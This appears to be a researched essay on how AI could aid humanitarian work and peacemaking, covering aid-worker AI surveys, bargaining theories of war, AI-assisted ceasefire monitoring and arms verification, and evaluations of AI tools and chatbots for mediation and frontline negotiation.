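Many aid workers use AI that their employer did not choose. The figures cited on this, for example in Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, come from two Humanitarian Leadership Academy surveys, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) and its follow-up, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026).

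| | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 2,539 | 1,729 |
| Have used AI tools | 93% | 95% |
| Use them daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| Say their employer has a formal AI policy | 22% | 23% |
| Think AI has led to better decisions | 38% | 54% |

In January 2026, 45 per cent of respondents said their employer had no AI policy. Only 13 per cent of people in local organisations reported having one, compared with 31 per cent in international charities and 39 per cent in UN agencies, although local staff were the most likely to use AI daily. About 30 per cent of respondents already used AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

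The 95 per cent figure is probably too high for the whole workforce. Respondents chose to take part, and the academy recruited many of them through its own online courses, so they are probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. Its partner in the surveys, Data Friendly Space, also owns an AI platform for aid work. The policy figures are percentages of respondents, not of employers, and some respondents may not know their employer's rules. The increase from 22 to 23 per cent is small enough that it could be due to chance.

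Most respondents who use AI for work use commercial tools such as ChatGPT. If a caseworker pastes a list of rape survivors into a free chatbot to translate it, the survivors' names go to a company that may have no agreement with the charity. The survey results don't show how often this happens. A written policy would help only if staff followed it. UN agencies are the most likely to have AI policies, but the Rohingya and Gaza cases both involved UN agencies, and UNHCR already had a rule requiring a full assessment.

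### What happens without the tools?

People who favour adoption reply that human systems exclude people too. Magan Naidoo, WFP's data chief, told Mukherjee that staff who search millions of records for duplicates take an immense amount of time and still make mistakes. In Madagascar, WFP auditors found weak safeguards on how recipients were selected in an operation that used little digital technology. Their findings support the claim that older methods go wrong, but don't show that an AI tool would have made fewer errors.

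Delay also harms people. If checking the camp's list by hand holds up everyone's food for three days, the 10,000 people lose 30,000 days of food in total, five times the 6,000 lost through the program's errors. Some would still prefer the delay, because going three days without rations is less dangerous than going thirty.

Withholding a tool that finds duplicates also leaves some people with two rations and others with none. In the example with 500 duplicates, removing every flagged record frees 650 rations. If the agency gives them to people on a waiting list, 650 people gain food and 200 lose it. If donors cut the budget instead, nobody gains food and the 200 still lose it. The argument for the tool depends partly on where the savings go, which WFP's published totals don't show.

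To compare the two methods in a given camp, the agency could have the program and its usual team judge the same records separately, then send people to visit the households and check the results. The visitors could concentrate on records that at least one method rejected, since only those can include wrong rejections, and check a smaller sample of the rest for missed duplicates. They should count errors separately for women, minorities and disabled people, and record how long each wrongly rejected person waits for food. They should also visit some shelters at random, because neither method can find people who were never on the list. If the program wrongly rejects no more people than the staff do, treats no group much worse and gets food out sooner, the agency would find it hard to justify not using it.

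A trial like this can't measure the danger posed by a supplier or a hostile government. To test the risk from a supplier, an agency can move one country's data to another system and see whether deliveries continue. WFP's technology staff have studied how to export the DOTS data, but by the time of the 2025 audit they had not presented a plan to the agency's leaders. The best evidence of the risk from a government is its past conduct. Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, which was reason enough to keep their fingerprints out of any list Bangladesh could pass on.

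## Could AI help rival states avoid war?

Preventing a war would help the people caught in it more than any improvement in relief. How AI could help prevent war depends on why governments fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. If two governments could foresee the likely result of a war, both would do better to agree on a settlement close to that result and avoid the losses. A serious dispute therefore does not by itself explain why they fight.

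### Room for a deal

Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side the equivalent of 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. B prefers any that leaves it more than 0.3, so A's share must stay below 0.7. Every division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 beats war for both sides. This is the bargaining range, and in general it runs

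from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*

where *p* is A's chance of winning, *a* is A's cost of war and *b* is B's. Its width is the total cost, here 0.2. If A becomes stronger, the range moves up but doesn't close, so strength alone can't explain a war.

The result assumes that the sides can divide what they are disputing and that their leaders don't seek out risk. Fearon thinks few disputed issues are truly indivisible, since governments can add money or concessions on other matters. For example, the United States bought Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid fighting over it.

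The model also treats each state as one person, but a ruler who keeps the gains while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses may personally lose almost nothing. Some of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would make "riskless warfare" seem normal. If each side's losses from war fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the range of deals both would accept would shrink to between 0.58 and 0.62.

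### Bluffs and broken promises

Governments have private information, meaning facts about their own forces or their will to fight that the other side lacks. Suppose B has secretly improved its air defences and puts A's chance of winning at 0.35. Adding its own 0.1 cost of war, B will now let A have at most 0.45. A still puts its chance at 0.6 and wants at least 0.5 after subtracting its own cost, so no division satisfies both. Small disagreements still leave a range of divisions that both sides would accept, but the range disappears when A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than the total cost of war, which is 0.2 here.

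A state with strong air defences could tell its rival about them, but a weak state would gain by making the same claim, so the rival has little reason to believe it. Proving the claim would also show the rival what to destroy or avoid. Japan had this problem with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more because its intelligence service was much better, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

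A government can also misjudge how much its opponent is willing to suffer. Say A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. B will accept a demand of 0.7 in either case, but will accept 0.9 only if its costs are high. Otherwise it fights, and war is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A on average, which is more than the certain 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a state that demands less is less likely to have to fight.

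A deal can fail even if nobody is lying or mistaken. A commitment problem arises when one side can't credibly promise to keep the deal later. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. States are in the same position when attacking first greatly improves their odds of winning. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.10 of what is in dispute. A deal must then give A a share of at least 0.65 to remove its temptation to attack and at most 0.55 to remove B's, so no deal can do both.

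The table compares these cases. War costs each side 0.1 except where the table gives another figure.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| War costs each side only 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| B puts A's chance at 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B puts A's chance at 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | None |
| A's chance is 0.65 if it strikes first, 0.55 if B does | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
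| A's chance is 0.75 if it strikes first, 0.45 if B does | 0.65 | 0.55 | None |

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often enough to eliminate the bargaining range. Europe's powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and had been at peace. More often, a first-strike advantage narrows the range, which makes every bluff and misjudgement more dangerous. A state that expects its rival to overtake it has a related motive to fight early. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to the race for superintelligence.

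### Would AI bring the estimates closer?

Analysts who have the same facts about tanks, terrain and morale still disagree about who would win because the problem is so complex. AI could reduce this disagreement. If two defence ministries gave the same evidence to equally good systems, the forecasts would probably differ less than their generals' guesses do. The two sides don't need to agree exactly, since in the example, narrowing the gap between their estimates from 0.25 to 0.15 would reopen the range.

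Secrets are a harder problem, and AI may make it worse. If a state's AI finds a weakness in a rival's radar network that the rival doesn't know about, the state would lose its advantage by revealing it. The state's estimate of its chances of winning rises while the rival's estimate stays the same, much as in 1904.

The tests reported so far are of this private kind. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) cites reports that Rhombus Power, a security consultancy, and contractors working with American special forces have tried using machine learning to predict enemy attacks. Erskine and Miller expect governments to start using AI directly in decisions about going to war. They also warn that people tend to trust computer output, and that a fluent language model seems to have weighed the matter as a person would. A leader who believes it has done so will be harder to talk out of an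 optimistic estimate. AI forecasters now match superforecasters in open contests, but those contests rely on public facts and hundreds of questions. Estimates of who would win a particular war depend on secrets, and such wars are too rare for anyone to measure the estimates' accuracy.

Rival states might instead use AI together to reach agreements. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, an essay on national strategy, proposes that AI systems search for deals that benefit both sides, including some too complex for people to work out on their own. Governments could compare several systems with different biases, so no single system would have to be impartial. The essay concedes that states may recognise a shared interest and still not act on it. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question when AI will surpass people at negotiation, and say better diplomacy is one possible result. AI-assisted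 bargaining between rival states remains a proposal, although mediators have begun to use AI in talks within countries.

In principle, a sealed system could take in both armies' secrets and reveal only a probability of victory. It would leak less than a meeting of generals, though if the result had surprised Russia in 1904, Russia could still have inferred that Japan was hiding something. The bigger difficulty is that each side would gain by entering false data, so someone would have to check the actual tanks and missiles.

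### From a bang in the night to a reported violation

Monitoring means watching whether the parties keep an agreement, and verification means judging whether they have carried out a specific promise, such as withdrawing heavy guns. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sets out how technology could be used for both in Ukraine. The front there is more than 1,000 kilometres long, so a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide would give monitors at least 15,000 square kilometres to watch, some of it full of mines.

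If a shell lands in the buffer zone at night, microphones and seismic sensors record the blast, and small differences in when the sound reaches them help locate it. A thermal camera on a mast may catch a flash. A drone then photographs the crater, and satellite images from before and after may show that a gun has left its depot. Data fusion matches these records by time and place and works out which event best explains them. In Kemp's design, AI could help with data fusion in a centre that both sides can use, and outside analysts would assist. A joint body would take up serious violations.

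Combining data from weak sensors can make them much more useful. Suppose shelling hits one sector on one night in 100. An acoustic sensor detects 90 per cent of these attacks but also gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of quiet nights, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are right. If a seismic sensor performs equally well and the software reports an attack only when both respond, about 77 per cent of the reports are right. However, the combined system misses 19 per cent of attacks, compared with 10 per cent for the acoustic sensor alone. The calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a quarry blast would set off both.

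The technology company Hala Systems has used this approach in war. In Syria, the White Helmets had warned people of air raids with walkie-talkies and sirens that volunteers switched on by hand. From 2016 Hala developed Sentry, which raises an alarm when several credible reports of incoming aircraft agree, according to Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (2023). Hala says in MIT Solve's *Hala Systems* that Sentry uses human observers, acoustic sensors and AI that predicts where the next strike will land, and that it gives more than 2 million civilians 7 to 10 minutes of warning.

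Hala's chief executive told a forum in Stockholm in 2025 that its AI had since supported ceasefire monitoring in Yemen and Ukraine. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* reports that this work combined satellite image analysis, data fusion and cryptographic verification, but gives no error rates. Success with air-raid warnings in Syria wouldn't show that the AI is reliable enough to monitor ceasefires, because a false alarm sends a family to a cellar for a while, whereas a false accusation of shelling could end a truce.

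Cryptographic verification can protect the evidence from tampering. In a typical scheme, a program computes a short fingerprint of each image as the camera takes it. If either army later alters an image, it will no longer match the original fingerprint, so neither can doctor images unnoticed. The fingerprint can't show whether someone staged the scene.

### Blind spots and broken cameras

Satellite analysts need contrast as well as sharp images. In MERIP's interview *Mapping Destruction* (2026), the geographer Jamon Van Den Hoek explains that optical images can't reveal a completely camouflaged object at any resolution. Bad weather also hampers drone cameras. Dando (2025), who works on verifying the nuclear test ban at the Norwegian institute NORSAR, argues that seismic and acoustic analysis is now a cheap way to support monitoring. These methods can detect explosions that cameras can't see.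 But some of the sensors would have to go into bunkers, as Kemp notes, and they can't detect a gun that isn't fired.

Even a correct detection may not show who was responsible. A security expert quoted in UATV's *The Easter ceasefire exposed the weakness of temporary silence regimes* points out that remote tools record explosions and troop movements but can't establish intent. A crater could be the work of an army, a disobedient unit or someone who wants the other side to take the blame. The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* warns that cheaters benefit from this ambiguity. It also distorts public reports, because each government can quote the violations that suit it.

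The most extensive trial took place in Ukraine before the full invasion, where monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) used more technology than any earlier ceasefire mission, including drones, fixed cameras, satellite images and acoustic sensors. Fighters shot at the equipment and interfered with the drones. The Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine* reports that lights and lasers could blind the cameras, though the blinding was itself a clue to nearby activity. Breaking a camera is less politically damaging than attacking a person, and it lets a party see how the monitors react. Adding equipment can therefore increase the number of violations, including some that would not have happened without it.

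Russia invaded in 2022 despite all this monitoring. The mission had no power to punish anyone, so this one failure doesn't prove that sensors are useless. But there is also little evidence that they work. *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (Sticher and Verjee, 2023) found that researchers knew little about when such technology makes parties keep a ceasefire.

A simple rule shows what monitoring can achieve. Cheating pays when

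*G* > *d* × *F*

Monitoring deters a state from breaking a ceasefire if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance that monitors detect the violation and identify the culprit. If the gain is worth 10 and the penalty 15, monitors have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. AI may raise that chance, but even perfect detection won't deter violations if there is no penalty. Ukraine accuses Russia of breaking 25 ceasefires since 2014, and CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* concludes that lasting ceasefires need security guarantees as well as monitors.

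Monitoring can also help before anyone breaks the deal. A government that intends to cheat has more to lose from close inspection, so accepting it is some evidence of good faith. Unlike mobilising troops, which also shows that a government is serious, agreeing to sensors doesn't make war more likely. Each army has a selfish reason to install sensors on its own side of the line, because sensors there are most likely to detect the enemy's violations.

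### When monitoring helps the attacker

A map that proves one side has withdrawn its guns also shows the other side where they are. Kemp describes a fine line between monitoring and gathering intelligence, and the OSCE mission found that the parties could mistake one for the other. In the bargaining example, if shared images raise A's chance of winning with a first strike from 0.65 to 0.75 and help B equally, the bargaining range disappears and the monitoring has created a commitment problem.

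The monitors can reduce this danger by reporting whether each side is complying instead of where its weapons are. Kemp suggests an alarmed perimeter around stored weapons, which would reveal whether a gun had left without tracking the army's other equipment. Delaying the release of images would also make them less useful for targeting, though it would slow the response to a real violation. Either side could still benefit from stealing the full data, so a central archive needs strong protection.

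Whether both sides accept a monitoring system also depends on who runs it. NATO's planned satellite project, SINBAD, will use AI to detect changes over large areas and alert allies, according to Kyiv Independent's *NATO expands satellite surveillance to monitor Ukraine, eastern flank*. The project could deter Russia, but Russia is unlikely to accept an opposing alliance as a neutral monitor. The European Union announced in May 2026 that it would strengthen its Satellite Centre to help monitor a future ceasefire, according to United24 Media's *EU Eyes Satellite Surveillance System for Future Ukraine Ceasefire Monitoring*. Kemp favours an international mission with its own equipment, which both sides would have to accept.

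The Counteroffensive's *New evidence* reports that in October 2026 Ukraine had its longest uninterrupted ceasefire since 2022, but Russian attacks on civilian infrastructure also became heavier. Any monitoring agreement would have to specify which attacks it covers. Otherwise, a party could keep the truce at the front while bombing power stations.

Simpler equipment has already been used elsewhere. Grand-Clément's work for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) describes motion-sensing cameras along the buffer zone in Cyprus, and radars, tethered balloons and drones in Mali. Remote cameras replaced observers on the Red Sea island of Tiran in 2022. A small island or a fixed line is much easier to watch than Ukraine's front, so these cases support starting with a few crossings or depots.

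### Counting missiles without inspectors

Arms limits face the same commitment problem, but missile silos are easier to watch than drones because they can't move. UNIDIR (2025) proposes that a state prove it is keeping to a limit by showing that some of its silos are empty. The state would make a cryptographically protected declaration that it couldn't change later. A public random-number generator would then help select which silos to display, and satellites would photograph them.

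If a state declares 100 silos empty but hides missiles in 10 of them, opening 10 at random has a 67 per cent chance of exposing the lie. Opening 20 raises that to 90 per cent. However, the method checks only known silos, so it would miss a missile on a truck in a forest.

*Inspections Without Inspectors*, from the Federation of American Scientists, makes a related proposal for the United States and Russia. The two countries would exchange data, expose weapons for satellites to count, and keep to the limits of New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Random selection and satellite photography don't depend on AI, which would mainly help analysts compare more images faster. These schemes are still proposals, and they would reveal where weapons are. The added danger is smaller for silos than for mobile forces, because a rival usually knows where the silos are already.

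### Talking during a crisis

Language models could translate a rival's message, compare it with earlier ones and flag ambiguous phrases such as "necessary measures", which might mean sanctions or troops. This would help most with honest misunderstandings, such as when a drone strays over a border or a local commander opens fire without orders. In such cases both governments want to clear the matter up and have little reason to lie.

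Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed text, which gave translators time and left a record. For Ukraine, The Loop proposes a joint commission that would connect the two armies as well as their political leaders, so that officers could settle minor violations. AI translation on such a line would be untested but fairly cheap to try in joint exercises, with human interpreters checking every message.

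Better translation doesn't make a threat believable or get leaders to ask questions they want to avoid. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders understood the warning but suspected a bluff. The German chancellor also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he didn't want to reveal how strongly Germany backed Austria's plans.

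Faster staff work could give leaders more time. If AI cuts a six-hour assessment to one hour, a president can spend the other five thinking or phoning allies. But the rival can't see how the president uses those hours. If striking first is a large advantage, the rival has to plan for an attack after one hour and may speed up its own decisions. The experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared this loss of time. Erskine and Miller describe a danger that could unfold even faster, in which two states' autonomous drones react to each other, or software responds to a cyberattack, before any leader has discussed it. Researchers have used war games to study how AI advisers behave when leaders do consult them.

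Two governments could agree to wait a set number of hours before responding to a minor incident with force, and to have people rather than AI make that decision. Neither could easily check the other's software, so the agreement would be hard to trust in the crises where it mattered most. It would be easier to keep if both sides' forces could survive a first strike, because waiting would then be less dangerous.

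## Can AI help mediators and negotiators?

Enemies who can't reach a deal on their own sometimes accept a mediator. The mediator can carry messages, suggest terms and hear in confidence what each side won't tell the other, but can't impose a settlement. *AI and the Future of Mediation* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, 2026) describes mediation teams as often small, short of time and lacking secure help with analysis. The report, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts.

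### Before, during and after the talks

Before talks begin, a mediator has to find out who matters, what each of them wants and who could wreck a deal. The workshop found that mediators struggle most with complicated sets of actors and scattered information, the two main problems at this stage. In the imagined crisis over the wells, a language model drafting the mediator's brief could sort several hundred documents and link every claim about a faction to its source.

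Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built a similar tool for diplomacy from open-source software. It collects transcripts, speeches and other material in a searchable database, according to Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column. Balakrishnan finds it very useful but says people can delegate work, not responsibility.

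During talks, a mediator moves between the parties and watches for changes in what they might accept. AI can translate and compare drafts. If the sixth draft has "armed groups" leaving the district and the seventh has "fighters" leaving the town, a program can flag both changes before anyone signs. AI can also suggest a few new options during a break. But mediators seem to use it mostly to prepare. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, which covers dispute resolution in general, quotes an interviewee who had spoken to many mediators and found none who used AI between private meetings with the parties. The AI Negotiation Forum, which surveyed practitioners in October and November 2026, may provide better figures when it discusses the findings in January.

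After an agreement, AI could help monitor ceasefires and keep track of who has promised what by when. Atalan and colleagues think AI is most credible in tasks like these, where the mediator stays in control, and doubt that it should replace the mediator's judgement. They recommend starting with a small trial of a tool that simulates negotiations.

### How a negotiation simulator works

CSIS has built two tools for the war in Ukraine. One uses a language model to draft agreements, and the other estimates whether each side would accept a given set of terms.

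CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (February 2025) describes the drafting tool. The researchers collected the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks over Ukraine. A program searched these documents for relevant passages and added them to the language model's prompt, so the model relied less on memory. The researchers asked the model what past agreements had in common, then what the articles said about Ukraine, then what might block a deal, and finally for three draft agreements.

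| Draft | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Minimal | A ceasefire, and Russian troops leave Ukraine. No security guarantees and no outside monitoring |
| Moderate | Adds a buffer zone, monitors, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality. Ukraine regains some of its lost land |
| Comprehensive | Russia leaves all disputed territory and recognises Ukraine's borders. Each country promises to defend the other |

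The third draft would make Ukraine and Russia military allies. The minimal draft covers few subjects, but still requires Russia to withdraw its army and offers it little in return. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model dropped the alliance and let Ukraine join NATO later, but the same text kept Ukraine non-aligned. Earlier drafts were also inconsistent about territory until the researchers changed their prompts.

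A current model would probably avoid the contradiction about NATO, but a better model would not fix a gap in the documents. The collection contains only signed agreements, so it shows what a finished text looks like but not which offers the parties refused. Most of those agreements also ended civil wars, which makes them a doubtful guide to a war between two states.

The second tool, the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, tries to fill this gap. A user builds a deal from 20 provisions, such as easing sanctions on Russia or granting Ukraine NATO membership. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains that the team used AI to help find these provisions in peace proposals published since January 2024. Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations then gave each provision two scores from 0 to 10 for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, one for how well it meets that party's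 interests and one for how willing the party is to compromise on it. A statistical model adjusts for differences between the experts. Each party also has a minimum level of satisfaction, below which it would probably walk out, much like the limits of the bargaining range.

Suppose, for example, that the minimum is 5 for both Ukraine and Russia and that the program averages the scores of all the provisions in a draft. The scores below are invented.

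| Provision | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine gives up joining NATO | 2 | 9 |
| The West eases sanctions | 3 | 9 |
| Western states sign defence agreements with Ukraine | 9 | 3 |
| Russia returns deported Ukrainians | 10 | 5 |

A draft with only the first two provisions has an average score of 2.5 for Ukraine and 9 for Russia, so Ukraine walks out. Adding the defence agreements raises Ukraine's average to 4.7, which is still too low. Also adding the return of deported people brings the averages to 6 for Ukraine and 6.5 for Russia, and the draft passes.

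An average score can hide a provision that one side would never accept. Suppose Russia would reject any deal that included Western defence agreements, and the experts lowered Russia's score for that provision from 3 to 0. Its average would drop only to about 5.8, so the draft would still pass. A mediator could avoid this by asking the experts to mark such provisions separately.

The bigger limitation is that the scores are experts' opinions about what governments want. AI helped choose the provisions but did not score them, so a more capable model would not make the scores more accurate. The simulator is probably most useful for making experts write down their assumptions, because a mediator can then see where the experts disagree and ask the parties about those points.

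Atalan and colleagues call for tests designed for mediation. One option is to run practice talks in which each team has secret priorities, and check how often the teams accept drafts the tool rates as acceptable. Experienced mediators should also predict which drafts the teams will accept, since a tool that does no better than they do would save time at most.

### What six chatbots advised

Many people in a conflict have no mediator to ask and turn to a chatbot instead. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peace organisation in Spain, has tested the advice they might get. In the first test, described in *From Prompt to Peace* (2025), IFIT wrote three requests for help based on its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria and sent them to six language models.

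Two teams of five IFIT researchers graded the 18 answers without knowing which model had produced which. They used ten dimensions, including whether the answer asked about the user's goals and whether it warned of risks. According to IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025), a "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5. The pass mark was 50, equivalent to a "yes" on all ten dimensions. IFIT repeated the test a year later with the same six brands and requests, and reported the results in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

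| Score out of 100 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

In 2025 the models almost never asked anything before giving advice. They averaged 0.1 out of 10 for checking the user's goals and 0.2 for checking the context. Several asked only whether the user wanted a draft statement or manifesto. One told a user to contact Arab, Christian and Turkmen leaders in Aleppo without finding out whether that was safe. Another advised a civic leader in a war zone to "stay visible, organised, and persistent" without warning that this could be fatal.

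The lack of questions does not fully explain the low scores. The models still averaged only about 3.3 out of 10 on the other eight dimensions, where a "yes" earns 5. They scored highest on putting local people first, at 5.7.

The result depends partly on how IFIT ran the test. In 2025 it used free versions, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than the strongest systems these companies sold. That choice fairly tests what a local peacemaker without money would get, but it shows less about what a well-funded mediation team could do. IFIT also graded only one reply to each request. A user who went on to describe the dangers might have received better advice, although someone who doesn't know what to mention needs prompting from the model.

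Better instructions made a large difference. For IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025), researchers added a paragraph telling the models to follow basic practices of conflict resolution. ChatGPT's score rose from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek's from 20.7 to 50.3, so both passed, and the average across the models rose by 17.3 points. The researchers based the paragraph on their own scoring dimensions, so they were in effect telling the models what they would be scored on. They also used only two of the three scenarios. But people could add the same paragraph just as easily in real life, and a model that asks about danger when told to is still safer than one that doesn't ask.

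The 2025 score of 59.7 may therefore be a better guide than the 2026 score of 47.0 for a trained mediator who writes careful instructions, while the lower score is more relevant for a villager who types one question. Each score in the table comes from only three answers, so Gemini's drop of about 7 points could be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's gain of 22 points.

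IFIT wrote the criteria and its staff did the grading, so the scores measure how closely the advice follows IFIT's view of good practice. That view seems sensible, at least on asking about safety. The largest gap in the evidence is that the published scores have no human comparison. Even a score of 47 might be an improvement for someone whose only alternative is to ask a neighbour. IFIT could give the same requests to experienced mediators, and to the friends or local officials people would otherwise ask, and mix their written answers with the models' before grading.

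### Asking thousands of people

Lasting peace agreements often involve religious organisations, human rights groups and other parts of civil society, according to research that CSIS reviews in its report on drafting. A mediator can fit perhaps fifty people into a room and has to choose them, but software now makes it possible to consult thousands.

During Libya's peace process in late 2020, the UN used a platform called Remesh to collect and analyse the views of thousands of citizens. Investor.bg reports that it worked on ordinary mobile phones and in local dialects, which brought in more people than traditional consultations could have. On Remesh, people answer an open question in their own words and then vote on a sample of other people's answers. The software uses those votes to estimate how everyone would have voted on every answer, and groups people who think alike. A mediator can then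 see, within an hour or so, which ideas have support across the groups and which appeal to only one.

A large number of participants does not make the result representative. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people can take part and 70 per cent of them support a proposal, while only 40 per cent of those who can't take part support it. True support is 58 per cent, but the platform will show about 70 per cent whether a thousand people join or a million. Those left out are likely to be poorer, older or living under an armed group that monitors their phones. Fear can also change participants' answers.

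Public support doesn't bind the people with weapons either. The Libyan process set national elections for 24 December 2021, but they did not take place. The consultation may still have helped the UN understand what Libyans wanted, but it could not make rival leaders accept a vote they might lose.

The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group might endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people could reach agreement through fair discussion. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, people in Britain first wrote down their opinions on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several group statements from these opinions. Another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to pick a winner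 in a simulated election. The group then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and views within the groups tended to move closer together. The preference was fairly small. The human mediators were also laypeople, so the comparison doesn't show that the system would beat a professional.

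Morga Bello (2026) cites the experiment in slides for mediators in Ontario and asks at what point people still need a human mediator. The experiment provides little evidence about this for wars, because its participants had no armies, had nothing to lose by agreeing, and only had to like a statement rather than live with its consequences. A similar system could still help a mediator find wording that villagers on both sides of a dispute over wells could accept, but the mediator would then have to get the armed groups to accept it too.

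### Negotiating for a convoy

Aid workers also negotiate, usually with an army or armed group that controls a road. Unlike mediators, they are asking for something themselves. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could help aid workers prepare.

Aid negotiators often organise their notes with standard templates. One, the "island of agreement", separates facts and principles that both sides accept from those they dispute. A militia commander and a charity might agree that there is cholera in a camp and that children should get medicine, but disagree about whether the last convoy carried radios for the enemy. The negotiator can start with the cholera and suggest that both sides search the trucks together. Another template, the "iceberg", lists what the commander demands, then the reasons and values behind those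 demands. A third maps the people who could influence the commander.

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 background information on two real, anonymised cases and had it fill in each template 30 times. On a scale where 1 means the same, similarity between runs averaged about 0.98 for the first two templates and about 0.92 for the map of influential people, with some pairs as low as 0.77. For one case, they also compared the model's first two templates with versions that experienced negotiators had written, and similarity averaged 0.93 and 0.92 respectively. The model took seconds to fill in the templates, while the negotiators had taken a week or more.

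These results are less impressive than they look. The measure compares the general meaning of two texts, so "the commander will let the convoy pass" and "the commander won't let the convoy pass" could score as very similar. The model could also make the same mistake 30 times and appear perfectly consistent. In a stronger test, experienced negotiators would look for errors in templates without knowing whether a person or the model had filled them in, and count the errors that could put a driver in danger.

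Ma and colleagues also showed a video of the tool to 13 experienced negotiators and interviewed them. They thought it would be most useful for getting through long documents quickly and suggesting arguments they had not considered. Some already used ChatGPT at work. The negotiators worried about leaks, Western bias and colleagues who would stop doing their own analysis. One said that the key part of the job was travelling around the region to meet different groups. A model can only work from what someone has written down, and a commander may reveal a real worry only in person, after several visits.

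### A neutral tool or one side's?

A mediator looks for terms that every party can accept, while each party wants the best terms for itself. The same language model can help a mediator or one of the parties. Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, has taken part in talks with the United States over Ukraine. He told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that a negotiator can have AI comment on a possible agreement and then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's position, according to *AI assists in preparing for talks*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS.

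The Ukrainian report *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (UNN, 2026) interprets Dmitriev's remarks to mean that he was using AI on the Ukraine deal itself, but the remarks it quotes don't establish this. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* notes that Dmitriev did not say whether he had used AI to prepare for negotiations, and that he called for people to check its output every time. The timing made the remarks newsworthy, since Russia, Ukraine and the United States had resumed three-way talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November after a nine-month break.

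CSIS had done much the same for the other side when it asked its model for a draft closer to Ukraine's interests. Neither request is improper, because negotiators have always had lawyers and advisers to improve their texts. Working out which of its demands matter most and which it could trade away can even help a party move the talks forward. But a mediator could mistake a partisan draft for a neutral one, because a text revised twenty times in one side's favour can still read as smoothly as a compromise. The mediator should therefore ask who wrote the prompts as well as who wrote the draft.

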